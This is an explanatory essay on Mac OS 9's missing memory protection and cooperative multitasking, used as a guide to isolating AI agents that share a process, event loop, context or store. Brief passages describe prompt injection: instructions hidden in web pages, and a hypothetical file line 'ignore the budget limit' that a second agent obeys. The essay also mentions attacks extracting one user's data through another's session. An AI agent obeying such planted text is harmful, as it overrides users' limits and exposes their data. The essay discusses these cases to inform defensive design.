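# Mac OS 9's missing memory protection and cooperative multitasking as a guide to isolating AI agents that share a runtime

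## Applications, AI agents and what it means to share a runtime

Mac OS 9, which Apple released in 1999, was the last major version of the original Macintosh operating system. A user could keep several applications open at once, but they all shared the same unprotected memory, and each kept the processor until it handed it back. According to an O'Reilly account of the earlier System 7, any application could hog the processor and lock up the machine, and applications could write into each other's memory. CreativePro's *The Creative Toolbox*, a preview of Mac OS 9's successor, Mac OS X, describes how the whole system went down when one application crashed, and users lost their unsaved work.

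Many people and companies now run AI agents in an arrangement that looks similar to Mac OS 9's. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results until a task is done. Several agents often run inside one program, use one memory bank or work in one folder. One faulty application could bring down a Mac, and whether one faulty agent can bring down the others depends on what they share. The terms for describing what they share come from operating systems.

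### Processes, memory and processor time

A process is a running program that has its own memory and other resources, assigned by the operating system. A text editor and a mail program open on the same computer are two processes. An address space is the set of memory locations that a program can refer to. On a current Mac, the editor and the mail program can each store something at location 500,000, and the two items will be in different places in the memory chips. On Mac OS 9, location 500,000 was the same place for every application.

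Memory protection consists of hardware and operating-system checks that stop one program from reading or writing another's memory. If the editor tries to write to memory it isn't allowed to use, the processor blocks the write and the operating system closes the editor, while the mail program keeps running. The Mac magazine ATPM noted that applications could seem less stable after the move to Mac OS X, because the new system stopped them at the first illegal access. The old system often let the access pass, and the application crashed much later or not at all.

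The other two terms concern processor time. Under cooperative multitasking, a program runs until it gives up the processor. Apple's 1996 text *The Cooperative Multitasking Environment* told programmers to make an event call periodically so that other applications could run. A drawing program that computed for a minute without such a call held up every other application for that minute. Under preemptive multitasking, the operating system can take the processor from a program at any moment. A timer interrupts the drawing program after a few thousandths of a second, and the mail program can then run.

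Memory protection and preemption solve different problems, and designers have built systems with either one alone.

| | No memory protection between programs | Memory protection between programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative multitasking | Mac OS 9 applications | IBM's CICS, with transaction isolation turned on |
| Preemptive multitasking | AmigaOS | Current macOS, Windows and Linux |

AmigaOS ran on Commodore's Amiga computers from 1985. The AmigaOS Documentation Wiki's *Programming in the Amiga Environment* lists "Multitasking (without memory protection)" among its special features. A clock-driven scheduler divided processor time among programs, which could pass messages quickly without copying them because they all shared one address space. But any program could also switch multitasking off and leave it off, or overwrite the scheduler's data. Linus Torvalds, who wrote the Linux kernel,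 argued in 1996 that Amiga multitasking was therefore cooperative in practice. That stretches the usual meaning of the word, but he had a point, because preemption isn't reliable when any program can overwrite the scheduler's memory.

Protection without preemption is rarer. The best example is CICS, IBM's mainframe software for running many users' transactions, such as bank withdrawals, side by side, though it is not a whole operating system. IBM's *The quasi-reentrant task control block (QR TCB)* explains that a program on the main task block keeps control until its next request to CICS, and no other program on that block can run in the meantime. Memory protection is optional. IBM's *CICS storage protection facilities* explains that transaction isolation stops one transaction from accidentally overwriting another's data, but reduces performance somewhat because CICS has to open up each new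 page of memory to the task that asked for it.

CICS is also closer to a program that runs many agents than any desktop system is, because a running CICS system is a single address space, according to IBM's *Introduction to task control blocks (TCBs)*. The example has limits, since CICS protects its own code only against accidental overwriting, according to IBM's *CICS storage protection and transaction isolation*. CICS also removes a task that keeps control beyond a set interval, so a runaway program stalls other tasks only for a while.

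RISC OS, a desktop system that Acorn built for its own computers, belongs only partly in the same cell because its memory protection is not comprehensive. Its applications take turns cooperatively, and according to RISC OS Open, each one has the illusion of sole access to the application workspace while it runs. The window manager creates this illusion by mapping in an application's own pages of memory whenever it switches to that application.

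### An agent at work on a small task

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how an agent handles a request to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. It uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of a large language model (LLM) agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

The request first reaches the runtime, the program that runs the agents' loops, builds their prompts and carries out their tool calls. A tool is a program with a defined set of arguments that the runtime can execute when the model outputs a call to it. Here one tool fetches forecasts and another writes spreadsheets. The runtime combines the request with the descriptions of both tools, the earlier conversation and any relevant stored memory, such as the user's location, and sends them to the model as a list of messages. A model's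 context is the text it receives for one call, including instructions, history and tool results.

The model outputs structured text that names the weather tool and its arguments. The runtime parses this text, calls the weather service and appends the forecast to the list. It then sends the list back to the model, which this time outputs a call to the spreadsheet tool. The cycle ends when the model's output indicates that the task is complete, or when the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps.

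In this cycle the model only returns text, and the runtime acts on it. The model has no direct access to memory, files or the network. A faulty Mac application could write directly into another application's data, but a model's error can do this only if the runtime provides a tool that allows it, such as one that executes code in the runtime's own process. However, the model keeps nothing between calls. The context must supply all the information about the task so far, and anyone who can add text to it can change what the agent does next.

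Much of the time in the weather task is spent waiting for the model or the weather service. A runtime can run another agent during the wait, commonly by using an event loop, a scheduler inside one process that runs each task until it yields control. This is cooperative multitasking, as in Mac OS 9, even if the computer's operating system is fully preemptive. For example, the event loop can run a travel-planning agent while the weather agent waits for its forecast. If its code then spends a minute sorting a huge table without yielding, the weather agent can't read the forecast until the sort finishes, even if it has already arrived.

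### Four levels of sharing

People who say that two agents "share a runtime" can mean quite different things. The weather agent and the travel agent could share at any of these levels:

- One context. Text from more than one agent, tool or user goes into the same model call. The weather agent's notes and the travel agent's notes sit in one message list, and the model reads both at every step. All four runtimes that Pirch and colleagues examined put trusted and untrusted data into one context in this way.
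- One process. The agents are parts of a single running program, with one address space and often one event loop, though each may have a context of its own. Ke (2026), in *Quine*, describes the popular frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI as typically built like this, and points out that a crash in one agent can spread to the others.
- One shared store. More than one agent or user reads and writes the same memory bank, transcript or database. The agents may run on different machines, weeks apart. If the weather agent records the wrong home city in March, the travel agent can plan a trip from that city in April.
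- One set of files, tools or services. The agents work in the same folder, through the same calendar account, or against the same quota of calls to a model provider. They may never read each other's words, yet one can overwrite the other's spreadsheet or use up the day's allowance.

Separation at one level does not guarantee separation at the next. Ke gives the example of OpenHands and SWE-agent, two software engineering systems that run shell commands in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network and other resources a program can reach. The loop that calls the model runs outside the sandbox in a controller process, and if there are several agents, they are usually threads or similar units within that process. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise such a product as sandboxed even though its agents share a process.

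Harm can also spread from one level to another. For example, a wrong note in a shared store can affect an agent only after a runtime copies it into that agent's context. Contamination here means a harmful change in one agent's or user's result caused by something another agent or user left in shared state, even if nothing crashed and nobody attacked the system.

### Two ways to compare agents with operating systems

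Pirch and colleagues compare agents with operating systems in general, while Ke compares them with Unix-like systems. They differ on which parts of an agent correspond to which parts of an operating system.

| Part of an agent system | Pirch and colleagues | Ke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Untrusted user | Remote service that the process calls |
| Runtime | Kernel | Program inside each agent's process |
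| Context | Memory | Process memory, which is lost when the process ends |
| Files | Storage | Storage, shared unless someone separates it |
| Enforcer of limits | The runtime | The computer's actual kernel |

Pirch and colleagues start from security. A model can follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a web page, just as a person can fall for a phishing message, so the system has to stay safe whatever the model outputs. The runtime is responsible for that safety, like the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to hardware and files. Tools correspond to system calls, which programs use to request actions from the kernel.

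This comparison helps expose questions of permission, such as whether a weather tool should be able to read private email. It also helps explain the shared context. When a user chains ordinary programs in a script, the programs can't read each other's memory, and they exchange results only through explicit channels. But when an agent calls tools one after another, their results stay in the same context, where each result can influence the next call.

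But the "kernel" here does a kernel's job without having its protected position. A real kernel runs in a processor mode that ordinary programs cannot enter. In many of the runtimes that Pirch and colleagues discuss, the model, tool execution, memory management and file access all operate within one application's trust boundary. These runtimes are more like Mac OS 9, where applications could damage the system software, than like a modern kernel.

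The comparison also barely covers ordinary faults between agents that share a runtime. Its threat model covers attackers who use messages, files, websites or add-on skills. It treats the timer that starts jobs at set times as the counterpart of a scheduler, but that timer has no effect on an agent that will not give up the processor. The comparison does cover several users sharing one runtime, and the attacks it reports extracted one user's data through another's session in all four products, but it does not analyse plain crashes or freezes.

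Ke's working runtime, Quine, runs each agent as a process under POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems follow. The agent's identity is its process number, its instructions arrive as command-line arguments, and the number it returns on exit reports success or failure. The comparison between agents and programs is therefore literal, because the hardware protects each agent's memory from the others and an administrator can limit or kill an agent with the same commands as any other program. Crashes, hangs and runaway memory use, the classic Mac troubles, all have clear equivalents among Quine's agents.

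Meaning is not. A kernel checks whether a process may read a file, and has no way to check whether a sentence in the file is false or is an instruction in disguise. Ke is frank about other gaps. Permissions settle what an agent may open but not which of those things matter to its task. Unix also has no general way to undo the effects of a failed attempt while keeping what the agent learned from it. (A third mapping, from Vonng, in *Agent OS*, treats the model as the processor and the context as its working memory, which suits questions of capacity better than questions of isolation.)

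The difference between the two maps shows when something goes wrong. Suppose the weather agent and the travel agent run as separate processes, and the weather agent saves a file containing the line "ignore the budget limit", which the travel agent later reads and obeys. On Ke's map every step was legal, since one process was allowed to write the file and the other was allowed to read it. On the map of Pirch and colleagues this is a failure of the runtime, which should have labelled the text as untrusted and checked the purchase that followed. Suppose instead that the weather agent exceeds its memory limit. On Ke's map the kernel ends only that process, and the travel agent continues. The other map can't be used to predict the outcome, because it doesn't specify whether the two agents were in the same process.

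## How one application could corrupt or halt Mac OS 9

Mac OS 9 inherited its memory design from the first Macintosh, which went on sale in 1984 with 128 KB of memory. That machine ran one application at a time and had no hard disk. Its processor, the Motorola 68000, did not support virtual memory, which uses disk space as if it were extra memory. Based on OSdata's memory map of the early models, the operating system and the application had to share the roughly 106 KB below the screen image in memory.

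Memory protection would have done little for the owner of a machine that ran one application at a time. A faulty application had no other application to damage, and the system discarded its whole area of memory when it quit. If it damaged the system software, the user restarted and lost the one open document.

The engineers worried more about gaps in memory. As programs request and release blocks of memory, the free space ends up scattered between the blocks still in use. If an application has two free gaps of 12 KB each and requests 20 KB, there is enough free memory, but not in one piece. The Macintosh merged the gaps by sliding blocks together, so programs needed a way to find blocks that had moved.

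Then people wanted to run several applications at once. In *Classic*, the blogger Dr. Drang (2026) attributes this partly to the Mac's consistent menus and keyboard shortcuts, which made users comfortable with many programs when many PC owners used only one. In 1985, Apple released Switcher, a utility that loaded applications into fixed slots in memory and let the user switch between them. MultiFinder, released in 1987, showed the windows of several applications together and let some of them work in the background. System 7 made MultiFinder a permanent part of the operating system in 1991.

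As Mac OS developed, Apple needed existing applications to keep working, and many of them relied on finding system data at known places in memory. Apple therefore gave each application a section of the same memory, with no barriers between the sections, and kept this scheme through Mac OS 9.

### How Mac OS 9 divided its memory

Apple's *About Memory* describes the layout. From the lowest address upwards, it was roughly this:

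| Part of memory | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| System global variables | The clock count, the height of the menu bar, pointers to system queues, the boundaries of the current application's memory |
| System heap | The operating system's own data and buffers, device drivers, extensions |
| Free memory | Nothing, or blocks on short loan to applications |
| Application partitions | One section for each open application, filled from the top of memory down |

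The system global variables, or low-memory globals, sat at fixed addresses that any program could read or write. Apple advised programmers to leave them alone, since most were undocumented and changing one could have unpredictable results. A few described the current application, and the system replaced their values whenever it switched applications.

A heap is an area from which programs take blocks of memory as they need them. The system had one heap, and each application had its own at the bottom of its partition. The application's global variables were at the top of the partition, along with some tables the system needed to run the application. The stack, which holds temporary data for running routines, started just below these and grew down towards the heap.

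The size of a partition came from the application's 'SIZE' resource, a small record that the programmer stored in the application's file. Apple's *Introduction to Processes and Tasks* explains that this resource held a preferred size and a minimum size. If the preferred amount wasn't available, the system might offer to open the application in less memory, but the application would not open with less than the minimum. The partition then stayed that size however little of it the application used. If an application had 8 MB but needed only 2 MB, other applications couldn't use the remaining 6 MB. To reduce this problem, the system could lend an application free memory from outside its partition for short jobs such as copying a large file.

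An application's partition limited how much memory it could request, but not where it could write. Nothing checked whether a write fell inside the partition, so a programmer's addressing mistake could make an application write outside it. Turning on virtual memory, which System 7 had introduced, did not prevent this, because it enlarged the address space but all applications still shared it.

### A wrong write in one application and a crash in another

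The example below also involves handles, which Mac programs use to find memory blocks that can move. Apple's *Introduction to Memory Management* describes a handle as a two-step reference. The handle contains the address of a master pointer, which contains the address of the block. When the system moves the block, it updates the master pointer. The master pointer itself never moves, so the handle still works.

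Suppose a statistics program, A, has the memory partition from location 3,000,000 to 3,999,999, and a word processor, B, has the one from 4,000,000 to 4,999,999. (Real partitions did not have such round boundaries.) The user has a letter open in B, and its text begins at 4,310,000. B's master pointer for the letter, at location 4,020,000, therefore contains the number 4,310,000.

A keeps an array of 1,000 numbers, each four bytes long, starting at location 3,700,000. To find entry *n*, it calculates 3,700,000 + 4*n*. The user opens a damaged data file, and A reads an entry number of 80,000 from it where the original file had 800. A's programmer forgot to check that the number was below 1,000. The calculation gives

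3,700,000 + 4 × 80,000 = 4,020,000

and A stores its value, say 12, at that location. The processor carries out the write like any other. A shows no error, and the user finishes with the statistics and quits A.

Ten minutes later the user saves the letter. B follows its handle to location 4,020,000, reads 12 where 4,310,000 used to be, and starts copying from location 12, which is in the system's part of memory. B may save a file of nonsense or crash. If the user had typed another paragraph first, B might have written that paragraph over the system's data and crashed the whole machine.

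Whichever of these happens, the user sees the word processor fail and blames it. Its programmers will find no fault in the letter or their own code, because the fault is in a program that is no longer open. The failure may not happen again. If the user had started the applications in the other order, A would have had the higher partition, and the same mistake might have overwritten unused memory. Memory protection would have stopped A at the moment of the write, while the damaged file was still on the screen as a clue.

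### Stale references and a growing stack

Besides arrays without bounds checks, the handle scheme created several other sources of wrong addresses. Following a handle took an extra step, so programmers often copied the master pointer and used the copy for speed. If the system then moved the block, it updated the master pointer but not the copy, which still pointed to the old location. Apple warned that this was easy to miss in testing, because the system usually moved blocks only when memory was short. A programmer with plenty of memory might never see a fault that customers with less free memory ran into often.

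A handle also went stale when an application released the block it referred to. The handle still held the address of the old master pointer, which the system could reuse for a different block. Apple considered a crash the best outcome of using such a handle and garbled data the worst, because the application could run for quite a while before anyone noticed the damage.

Most mistakes of this kind damaged the application that made them, but mistakes with memory borrowed from outside its partition could also damage other applications. Suppose an application borrows a block, returns it and keeps a copy of its address. The user then opens a second application, and the system places that application's partition over the same locations. The next time the first application writes to the old address, it changes the second one's memory.

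An application could also corrupt memory by writing through an empty handle, one whose master pointer was zero. The system was allowed to discard blocks that an application had marked as expendable, and it then set their master pointers to zero. Many modern systems immediately stop a program that tries to use location 0, but on the Mac it was ordinary memory. OSdata's map shows that on the early models the processor's vectors, a list of the addresses of the routines that handle interrupts and errors, started there. An application that wrote a long record through an empty handle would overwrite that list, and at the next interrupt the processor could jump to a meaningless address. Apple suggested that programmers store an odd number at location 0 while testing, so that following an empty handle would crash the machine immediately and reveal the mistake.

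The stack could also run into the heap. The Memory Manager, which allocated memory blocks, could stop the heap from growing past a set limit, but it could not stop the stack from growing down into the heap because programs didn't request stack space from it. A program whose routines called themselves too many times could therefore overwrite its own heap. About 60 times a second, a system task called the "stack sniffer" checked whether the stack had run into the heap and raised a system error if it had.

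The sniffer could detect a collision between the stack and the heap but could not prevent one. A 400 MHz processor, typical of new Macs in 1999, went through more than six million clock cycles between checks, so a stack could grow into the heap, overwrite part of it and shrink back without triggering the error.

### Extensions that changed every application

Some faults affected every application without any stray write to memory. Extensions were software that the system loaded into its own heap at startup, for example to add a feature or run a device. Many of them replaced parts of the operating system.

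Apple's *Trap Manager* explains how programs could patch system routines on Macs with the original family of Motorola processors. When an application called a system routine, such as FillRect, which fills a rectangle on the screen, it executed an instruction that the processor did not implement. The processor then jumped to a dispatcher, which looked up the routine's address in a table and jumped to it. The table was in ordinary memory, and a program could replace any address in it with the address of its own routine, called a patch. The patch ran and then usually jumped to the original routine.

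From MultiFinder onwards, each application had its own copy of the table, and the system switched copies when it switched applications. If a drawing program patched FillRect, only that program used the patch, which disappeared when the program quit. An extension's patch, however, applied to every application because it was in place before any of them started. A faulty extension patch to FillRect could crash the word processor and later the mail program, and nothing on the screen would identify the extension as the cause.

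Several extensions could patch the same routine. Each one saved the address in the table, replaced it with its own, and jumped to the saved address when it finished, so the patches formed a chain. If three extensions had patched FillRect and the second jumped to a wrong address, the remaining patch and the original routine never ran. Two extensions that each worked alone could fail together, or fail only when they loaded in a certain order. Users usually found the extension responsible by restarting with extensions turned off and adding them back a few at a time.

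The system used the separate tables to isolate applications' patches from one another, swapping data at each switch between applications without help from the hardware. This worked as long as every program installed its patches in the approved way, but it did not protect against a program that wrote to the wrong address.

### How applications handed over the processor

In the memory examples a program had to make a mistake with an address. To freeze the machine, it only had to be busy.

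An application handed over the processor by calling WaitNextEvent. This was the routine that every application used to find out what the user had done, such as pressing a key or clicking the mouse. The Process Manager, which launched and scheduled applications, used the same call to let others run. Apple's *Process Scheduling* gives the sequence:

1. The application calls WaitNextEvent and passes it a sleep value, the length of time for which it is willing to give up the processor if nothing happens.
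2. If an event is already waiting for the application, the call returns with that event and the application keeps the processor.
3. If no event is waiting, the Process Manager saves the application's state and restores that of another application. It gives this second application an event, often a null event, which means only that it has a chance to do some background work.
4. The second application runs until it calls WaitNextEvent itself. The Process Manager then goes back to the application in the foreground, the one the user is working with. If that application is still asleep, the next one in the background gets a turn.
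5. The first application becomes eligible to run again when an event arrives for it or when its sleep value runs out. It then has to wait until the application that is running makes its own call.

Mac OS 9 saved little state when it switched between applications. According to Apple's glossary, that state included the location and size of the application's partition and a copy of its low-memory globals. The contents of the partition stayed in place, where the next application to run could read or overwrite them.

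When the user clicked another application's window, the switch took two calls. At the first, the foreground application received a suspend event and tidied up, for instance by removing the highlighting from its window. At the second, the Process Manager brought the other application forward. The switch generally could not happen while the front window was a modal dialog box, which the user had to answer before doing anything else.

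WaitNextEvent measured the sleep value in ticks of 1/60 second. Apple called 60, or one second, a reasonable value. But Apple (1987) told programmers never to use a value above 50 in the background, because a bug in MultiFinder 1.0 could hang the machine. Apple had found this limit by trial on a Macintosh II and promised to fix the bug in the next release.

No fixed sleep value was right all the time. A program compressing files in the background might run for 3 ticks at each turn, on a job that needs 60 seconds of processor time. With a sleep value of 60, it runs for 3 ticks out of every 63, and the job takes 21 minutes even if the computer has nothing else to do. With a sleep value of 1, it runs for 3 ticks out of every 4 and finishes in about 80 seconds, but if the user is typing, the word processor repeatedly has to wait for the compressor.

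Letting users set the sleep value would not have solved this, because the best value depended on what the other applications were doing, which changed from minute to minute. A value that worked well while the user was at the desk would have needed changing when they left and again when they came back. Users could also easily have misread the setting, because it controlled how long a program gave up the processor, not how long it then ran. A preemptive scheduler needs no such setting because it decides many times a second which program needs the processor.

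### Twenty seconds without a call

Suppose an image editor, a word processor and a mail program are open, and the image editor is in front. The user applies a filter that takes 20 seconds to compute, and the editor does not call WaitNextEvent during the calculation.

| Time | What happens | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The user starts the filter | The image editor stops calling WaitNextEvent |
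| 2 s | The user clicks on the word processor's window | The system stores the click, and the window stays at the back |
| 5 s | The mail program's sleep value runs out | It is eligible to run but gets no time |
| 20 s | The filter ends and the image editor calls WaitNextEvent twice | The word processor comes forward, 18 seconds after the click |
| Just after 20 s | The word processor has no events waiting and calls WaitNextEvent | The mail program gets its turn, about 15 seconds late |

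The filter gives the right answer, and none of the three programs has a bug in the usual sense. If the filter had contained an endless loop, the table would have stopped after the third row, and the user would have had to force-quit the editor or restart the computer.

The remedy was to divide the calculation into short pieces and call WaitNextEvent between them. If the filter had called it every tenth of a second, the word processor would have come forward almost at once. But this took extra work that mostly benefited other companies' applications. The programmer had to store the filter's progress after each piece and prevent the user from closing or changing the picture before the filter finished.

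Some code still ran during those 20 seconds. As Apple noted, hardware interrupts could still break in. These are signals from devices that make the processor pause its current work to run a short routine. One such routine moved the pointer to follow the mouse, so a user could still move the pointer even though clicks had no effect. Timed routines that applications had installed through the Time Manager also kept running, whichever application had the processor. The system generally suspended routines tied to screen redrawing along with their application, unless the programmer had placed them in the system's part of memory.

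Apple told programmers to keep these routines as short as possible and never to let them allocate or move memory, because the interrupt might have arrived while the system was rearranging the heap. The routines could also cause the kind of damage described earlier. One low-memory variable, CurrentA5, showed where the current application kept its global variables. If a timed routine belonging to the mail program read CurrentA5 while the image editor was running, it got the location of the image editor's variables. If it then wrote to that location, it changed the image editor's data instead of the mail program's.

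The Mac's hardware could interrupt an application at any moment, and did so constantly. Apple could not simply use those interrupts to switch applications, because much of the system software relied on shared variables and could fail if a second program called a routine before the first call had finished. Cooperative multitasking protected this software by letting an application finish changing shared data before any other application ran, provided that it did not call WaitNextEvent partway through.

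### What Mac OS 9 did protect and preempt

Mac OS 9 did contain some memory protection and some preemptive multitasking, though neither separated one application from another.

The nanokernel was the only part of Mac OS 9 with protected memory. Apple described it as a small kernel that communicated directly with the Mac's PowerPC processor and provided low-level services such as interrupt handling. A stray write by an application could not damage the nanokernel, but it could damage the rest of the operating system. In the earlier example, the user would have lost the letter even though the nanokernel was undamaged.

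Mac OS 9's preemptive multitasking came from Multiprocessing Services, which let an application create tasks that ran independently of its main code. Version 2.0 came with Mac OS 8.6 and version 2.1 with Mac OS 9. A scheduler could interrupt these tasks at any time and share the processor among them. Apple's *Using Multiprocessing Services* says that the applications themselves still took turns cooperatively. Apple's *About Multitasking on the Mac OS* explains that in Mac OS 9.0 the scheduler treated all the applications together as a single item in its queue, the "Mac OS task". The scheduler could take the processor away from the whole group, but it did not choose which application ran during the group's turn.

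The image editor could have avoided the 20-second freeze by passing the filter to a preemptive task and continuing to call WaitNextEvent, checking now and then whether the result was ready. The word processor and the mail program would have kept working throughout. However, Apple's own sample code handed out the work and then waited for the answer without a time limit. Apple warned that an application that did this would hang because it could not call WaitNextEvent while it waited. The user would then have faced the same freeze, even though the filter was running in a preemptive task.

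Several restrictions kept most programs from moving their work into such tasks:

- A task could call directly only those system routines that Apple listed as safe. It had to request any others through the cooperative part of the system.
- It could not run code for the older Motorola processors, because the emulator for that code worked only inside the Mac OS task.
- Apple told programmers not to touch the low-memory globals from a task, since a different application might be current at the time.
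- Passing a message to a task took 20 to 50 microseconds, so Apple recommended tasks only for jobs of at least 200 to 500 microseconds.

These rules worked well for calculation and for reading and writing data, but not for drawing windows or responding to the user, which made up much of what a desktop application did. The tasks also had no memory protection from the application that created them. They shared its memory by design, so that several could each process part of the same image.

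### Force-quitting and restarting

A user could try to force a frozen application to quit by pressing Command-Option-Escape and confirming. This sometimes worked, but at other times the computer froze completely, or kept running for a while and then behaved strangely.

Apple warned that forcing an application to quit could leave corrupted data in memory. Its manual for the 1995 Power Macintosh 8500, available on ManualsOnline, told users to save their documents in the other applications after a force quit and then restart immediately. If the Restart command didn't respond, they were to try the power key, and then Command, Control and the power key together.

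The system could remove a failed application and reclaim its partition, but it had no record of what the application had written elsewhere. The user needed to restart because the failed application might have damaged other applications or the system heap, and only a restart replaced everything in memory with fresh copies. Restarting did not repair files on the disk, however. If a stray write had already changed a letter in the word processor's memory, a user who followed the manual and saved the letter before restarting made the damage permanent. The manual's advice was still sensible, because most of the open documents would usually be intact and restarting without saving would lose the changes in all of them.

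The frequency of these failures is hard to establish because the evidence is testimony. Jason Snell, a long-time Mac journalist, recalls that he often had to restart his Mac a dozen or so times a day in the 1990s. Dr. Drang backs up this recollection, and found the restarts so frustrating that he moved to Linux at the end of 1996. As early as 1988, Ezra Shapiro of *BYTE* magazine was recommending MultiFinder to people with a lot of memory and strong nerves, because he was always uneasy about crashes.

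Both accounts are the memories and opinions of heavy users who wrote about their computers, and an owner who ran one word processor all day probably had far fewer crashes. The accounts also describe systems older than Mac OS 9. The underlying design had not changed, but the accounts can't show how often Mac OS 9 crashed.

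## Several agents inside one operating-system process

A modern operating system protects processes from one another, but not the parts of one process from each other. Agents in the same process share an address space and usually take turns on one event loop, much as applications did on Mac OS 9. The rest of the computer is safer than it was then, because the operating system can still preempt the process and protect other processes' memory from it.

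### Which runtimes keep several agents in one process

Ke lists LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI among the systems that typically keep their agents in one process, along with systems that borrow operating-system vocabulary, such as AIOS and agentOS. Ke published this classification in March 2026 while arguing for the opposite design, so it is worth checking against what the vendors publish.

AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, can run several agents in one process, but it doesn't always do so. Microsoft's *Agent Runtime Environments* describes a standalone runtime, in which all agents run in the same process, and a distributed runtime. In the distributed runtime, worker programs run agents on different machines and a host passes messages between them. A single worker can still run several agents, so this runtime doesn't guarantee each agent its own process. The standalone runtime in Python is SingleThreadedAgentRuntime,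 which Microsoft recommends for development and standalone applications but not for heavy loads.

AutoGen is now in maintenance mode. VentureBeat reported that it will get bug fixes and security patches but no new features, and that Microsoft wants customers to move to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. The new framework does not separate agents any more than AutoGen does. In March 2026, Microsoft's migration guide described it as focused on single-process composition, with distributed execution still planned.

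The development server for LangGraph, which is made by the company LangChain, warns programmers that a blocking call in one run can slow down other runs in the same deployment. This warning makes sense only if runs share an event loop, and therefore a process. Ke describes CrewAI the same way as the other two.

OpenClaw is an assistant that people talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. OpenClaw's *Multi-Agent Routing* (2026) describes how its central program, the Gateway, can run "multiple isolated agents" in one process. "Isolated" here means that each agent has its own folder, sign-in details and chat history. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats each Gateway as one trust boundary, so people who don't trust each other need separate Gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

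### Where an event loop switches

Python and JavaScript programmers use `await` to mark where a task can hand control back to the event loop. When a task has to wait there, the loop runs the next ready task and returns to the first one after its result arrives.

`await` therefore does the job that WaitNextEvent did on Mac OS 9, and like WaitNextEvent, it does not always give other tasks a turn. If the result is already available, the Python task continues without yielding. According to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_core._single_threaded_agent_runtime*, AutoGen's runtime takes messages from a single queue, starts a task for each, and then awaits a sleep of zero seconds only so that other tasks can run.

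Suppose ten agents share an event loop, each compiling a report on a different city. Each agent sends a request to a model, waits two seconds for the reply, and needs a hundredth of a second of processor time to handle it. The requests go out almost at once, so the replies arrive at about the same time, and the loop has handled them all by 2.1 seconds. Running the agents one after another would have taken about 20 seconds. Programmers like event loops for this saving, which is large for agents because they spend most of their time waiting.

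Suppose the fourth agent's reply calls a tool that downloads statistics from a slow server. The tool makes an ordinary synchronous request, which does not return until the server answers, 30 seconds later.

| Agents | State at 2 seconds, when the download starts | What happens to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | They have just sent their second requests | The replies arrive at 4 seconds, and the loop reads them 28 seconds late |
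| 4 | It is downloading | It gets its statistics at 32 seconds |
| 5 to 10 | Their first replies have arrived, but the loop has not handled them | The loop handles them 30 seconds late |

If the tool had awaited the download, the fourth agent would have taken just as long, but each of the other nine could have completed about 14 more model calls during the download.

The image editor in the Mac example kept the processor busy for its 20 seconds, but here the processor is almost idle. While the process waits, the operating system gives processor time to other programs, but it can't give any to the other nine agents because all ten run on a single thread. Timeouts also become unreliable. If the first agent's request had a ten-second limit, its timer could not fire until the download ended and the loop resumed. It might then cancel a request whose reply had reached the computer long before.

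### Blocking calls in practice

A blocked event loop is quickly noticeable in a voice agent because the caller hears the effect. In *Diagnosing blocked event loops in LiveKit Agents*, Campbell (2026) writes that an agent built with LiveKit, a voice-agent framework, can go silent mid-call, ignore interruptions or drop the call. The event loop is single-threaded in both Python and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, so any synchronous call that doesn't yield holds up everything else on the loop. Campbell lists the usual causes, including database queries, web requests, parsing large files, running a model locally, and sleep calls left over from testing.

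Finding the code that caused a stall can be as hard as it was on the Mac. One of LiveKit's older warnings names a task that "took too long", but Campbell tells readers not to trust the name, because it is whichever task was running when the framework measured the stall, often an internal one. A newer monitor reports every stall of 100 milliseconds or more and, when it can, the line of code responsible. In Campbell's demonstration, it caught a 288-millisecond stall that had used only 10 milliseconds of processor time, which suggested that the code was waiting rather than doing a long calculation.

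The blocking call may be in a library that the agent's programmer didn't write, and the programmer could easily use that library without knowing that it blocks. A user of LangChain's forum reported in *Pull_prompt is making a blocking http request* that LangGraph's development server had stopped a call that fetched a stored prompt from LangSmith, another LangChain product. According to the accompanying warning, such calls "can degrade performance for everyone" and can prevent health checks, the regular requests that other software sends to test whether a server is working. LangChain's *How do I resolve ChatGoogleGenerativeAI blocking errors in LangGraph?* (2026) traces another blocking error to a client for Google's models, which read from the disk while signing in.

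LangGraph's checks are an improvement on Mac OS 9, which left users to discover the problem, but they are more advice than protection. The warning includes instructions for switching the check off, and the check recognises only certain blocking calls, so it can't stop a long calculation.

Agents can also hold each other up while the event loop is working normally, if they have to wait in the same queue. OpenClaw has had at least two such faults:

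- *Agents/nested lanes* (2026) quotes a release note from April 2026, according to which a long run started by one session had been blocking unrelated sessions across the whole Gateway. The fix gave each target session its own line.
- ClawKit describes a Discord listener that waited for each agent task to finish before it accepted another message. One long task could therefore freeze all incoming Discord messages. OpenClaw has since changed this too.

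The cause of a third case is unknown. SynapseAI's *Gateway freezes after nested subagent activity, stops all Telegram polling* summarises a report that all of a user's Telegram bots stopped responding at the same time after one agent had called others, and that only a restart helped. The process still answered health checks, so its event loop probably wasn't completely blocked.

OpenClaw's runtime also aborts any run that exceeds a time limit, which is ten minutes in the log that ClawKit reproduces. This works when an agent is waiting on something slow, but not when the event loop is blocked, because a Node.js timer needs the same loop.

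### What threads repair

The usual remedy is to move a blocking call to another thread. A thread is a separate line of execution within a process. The operating system can switch between threads at any moment, so moving the call brings preemption back. LlamaIndex's *Writing async workflows* recommends this remedy for database drivers, web requests and other libraries that offer only synchronous calls, and LangGraph's warning lists it as a quick fix. In the example, the fourth agent's download would wait in its own thread while the other nine agents continued.

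Long calculations are harder because the standard Python interpreter has a global lock that lets only one thread run Python code at a time. Campbell notes that the numerical library NumPy releases this lock during heavy calculations, so the event loop can run alongside them, but that code written purely in Python does not, and "a separate thread will still block the loop". This slightly overstates the problem, because the interpreter makes a thread release the lock every few milliseconds if another thread is waiting for it. The loop still runs, but less often and with delays. For a phone call this may be nearly as bad, so Campbell's advice to put heavy calculations in a separate process is sound.

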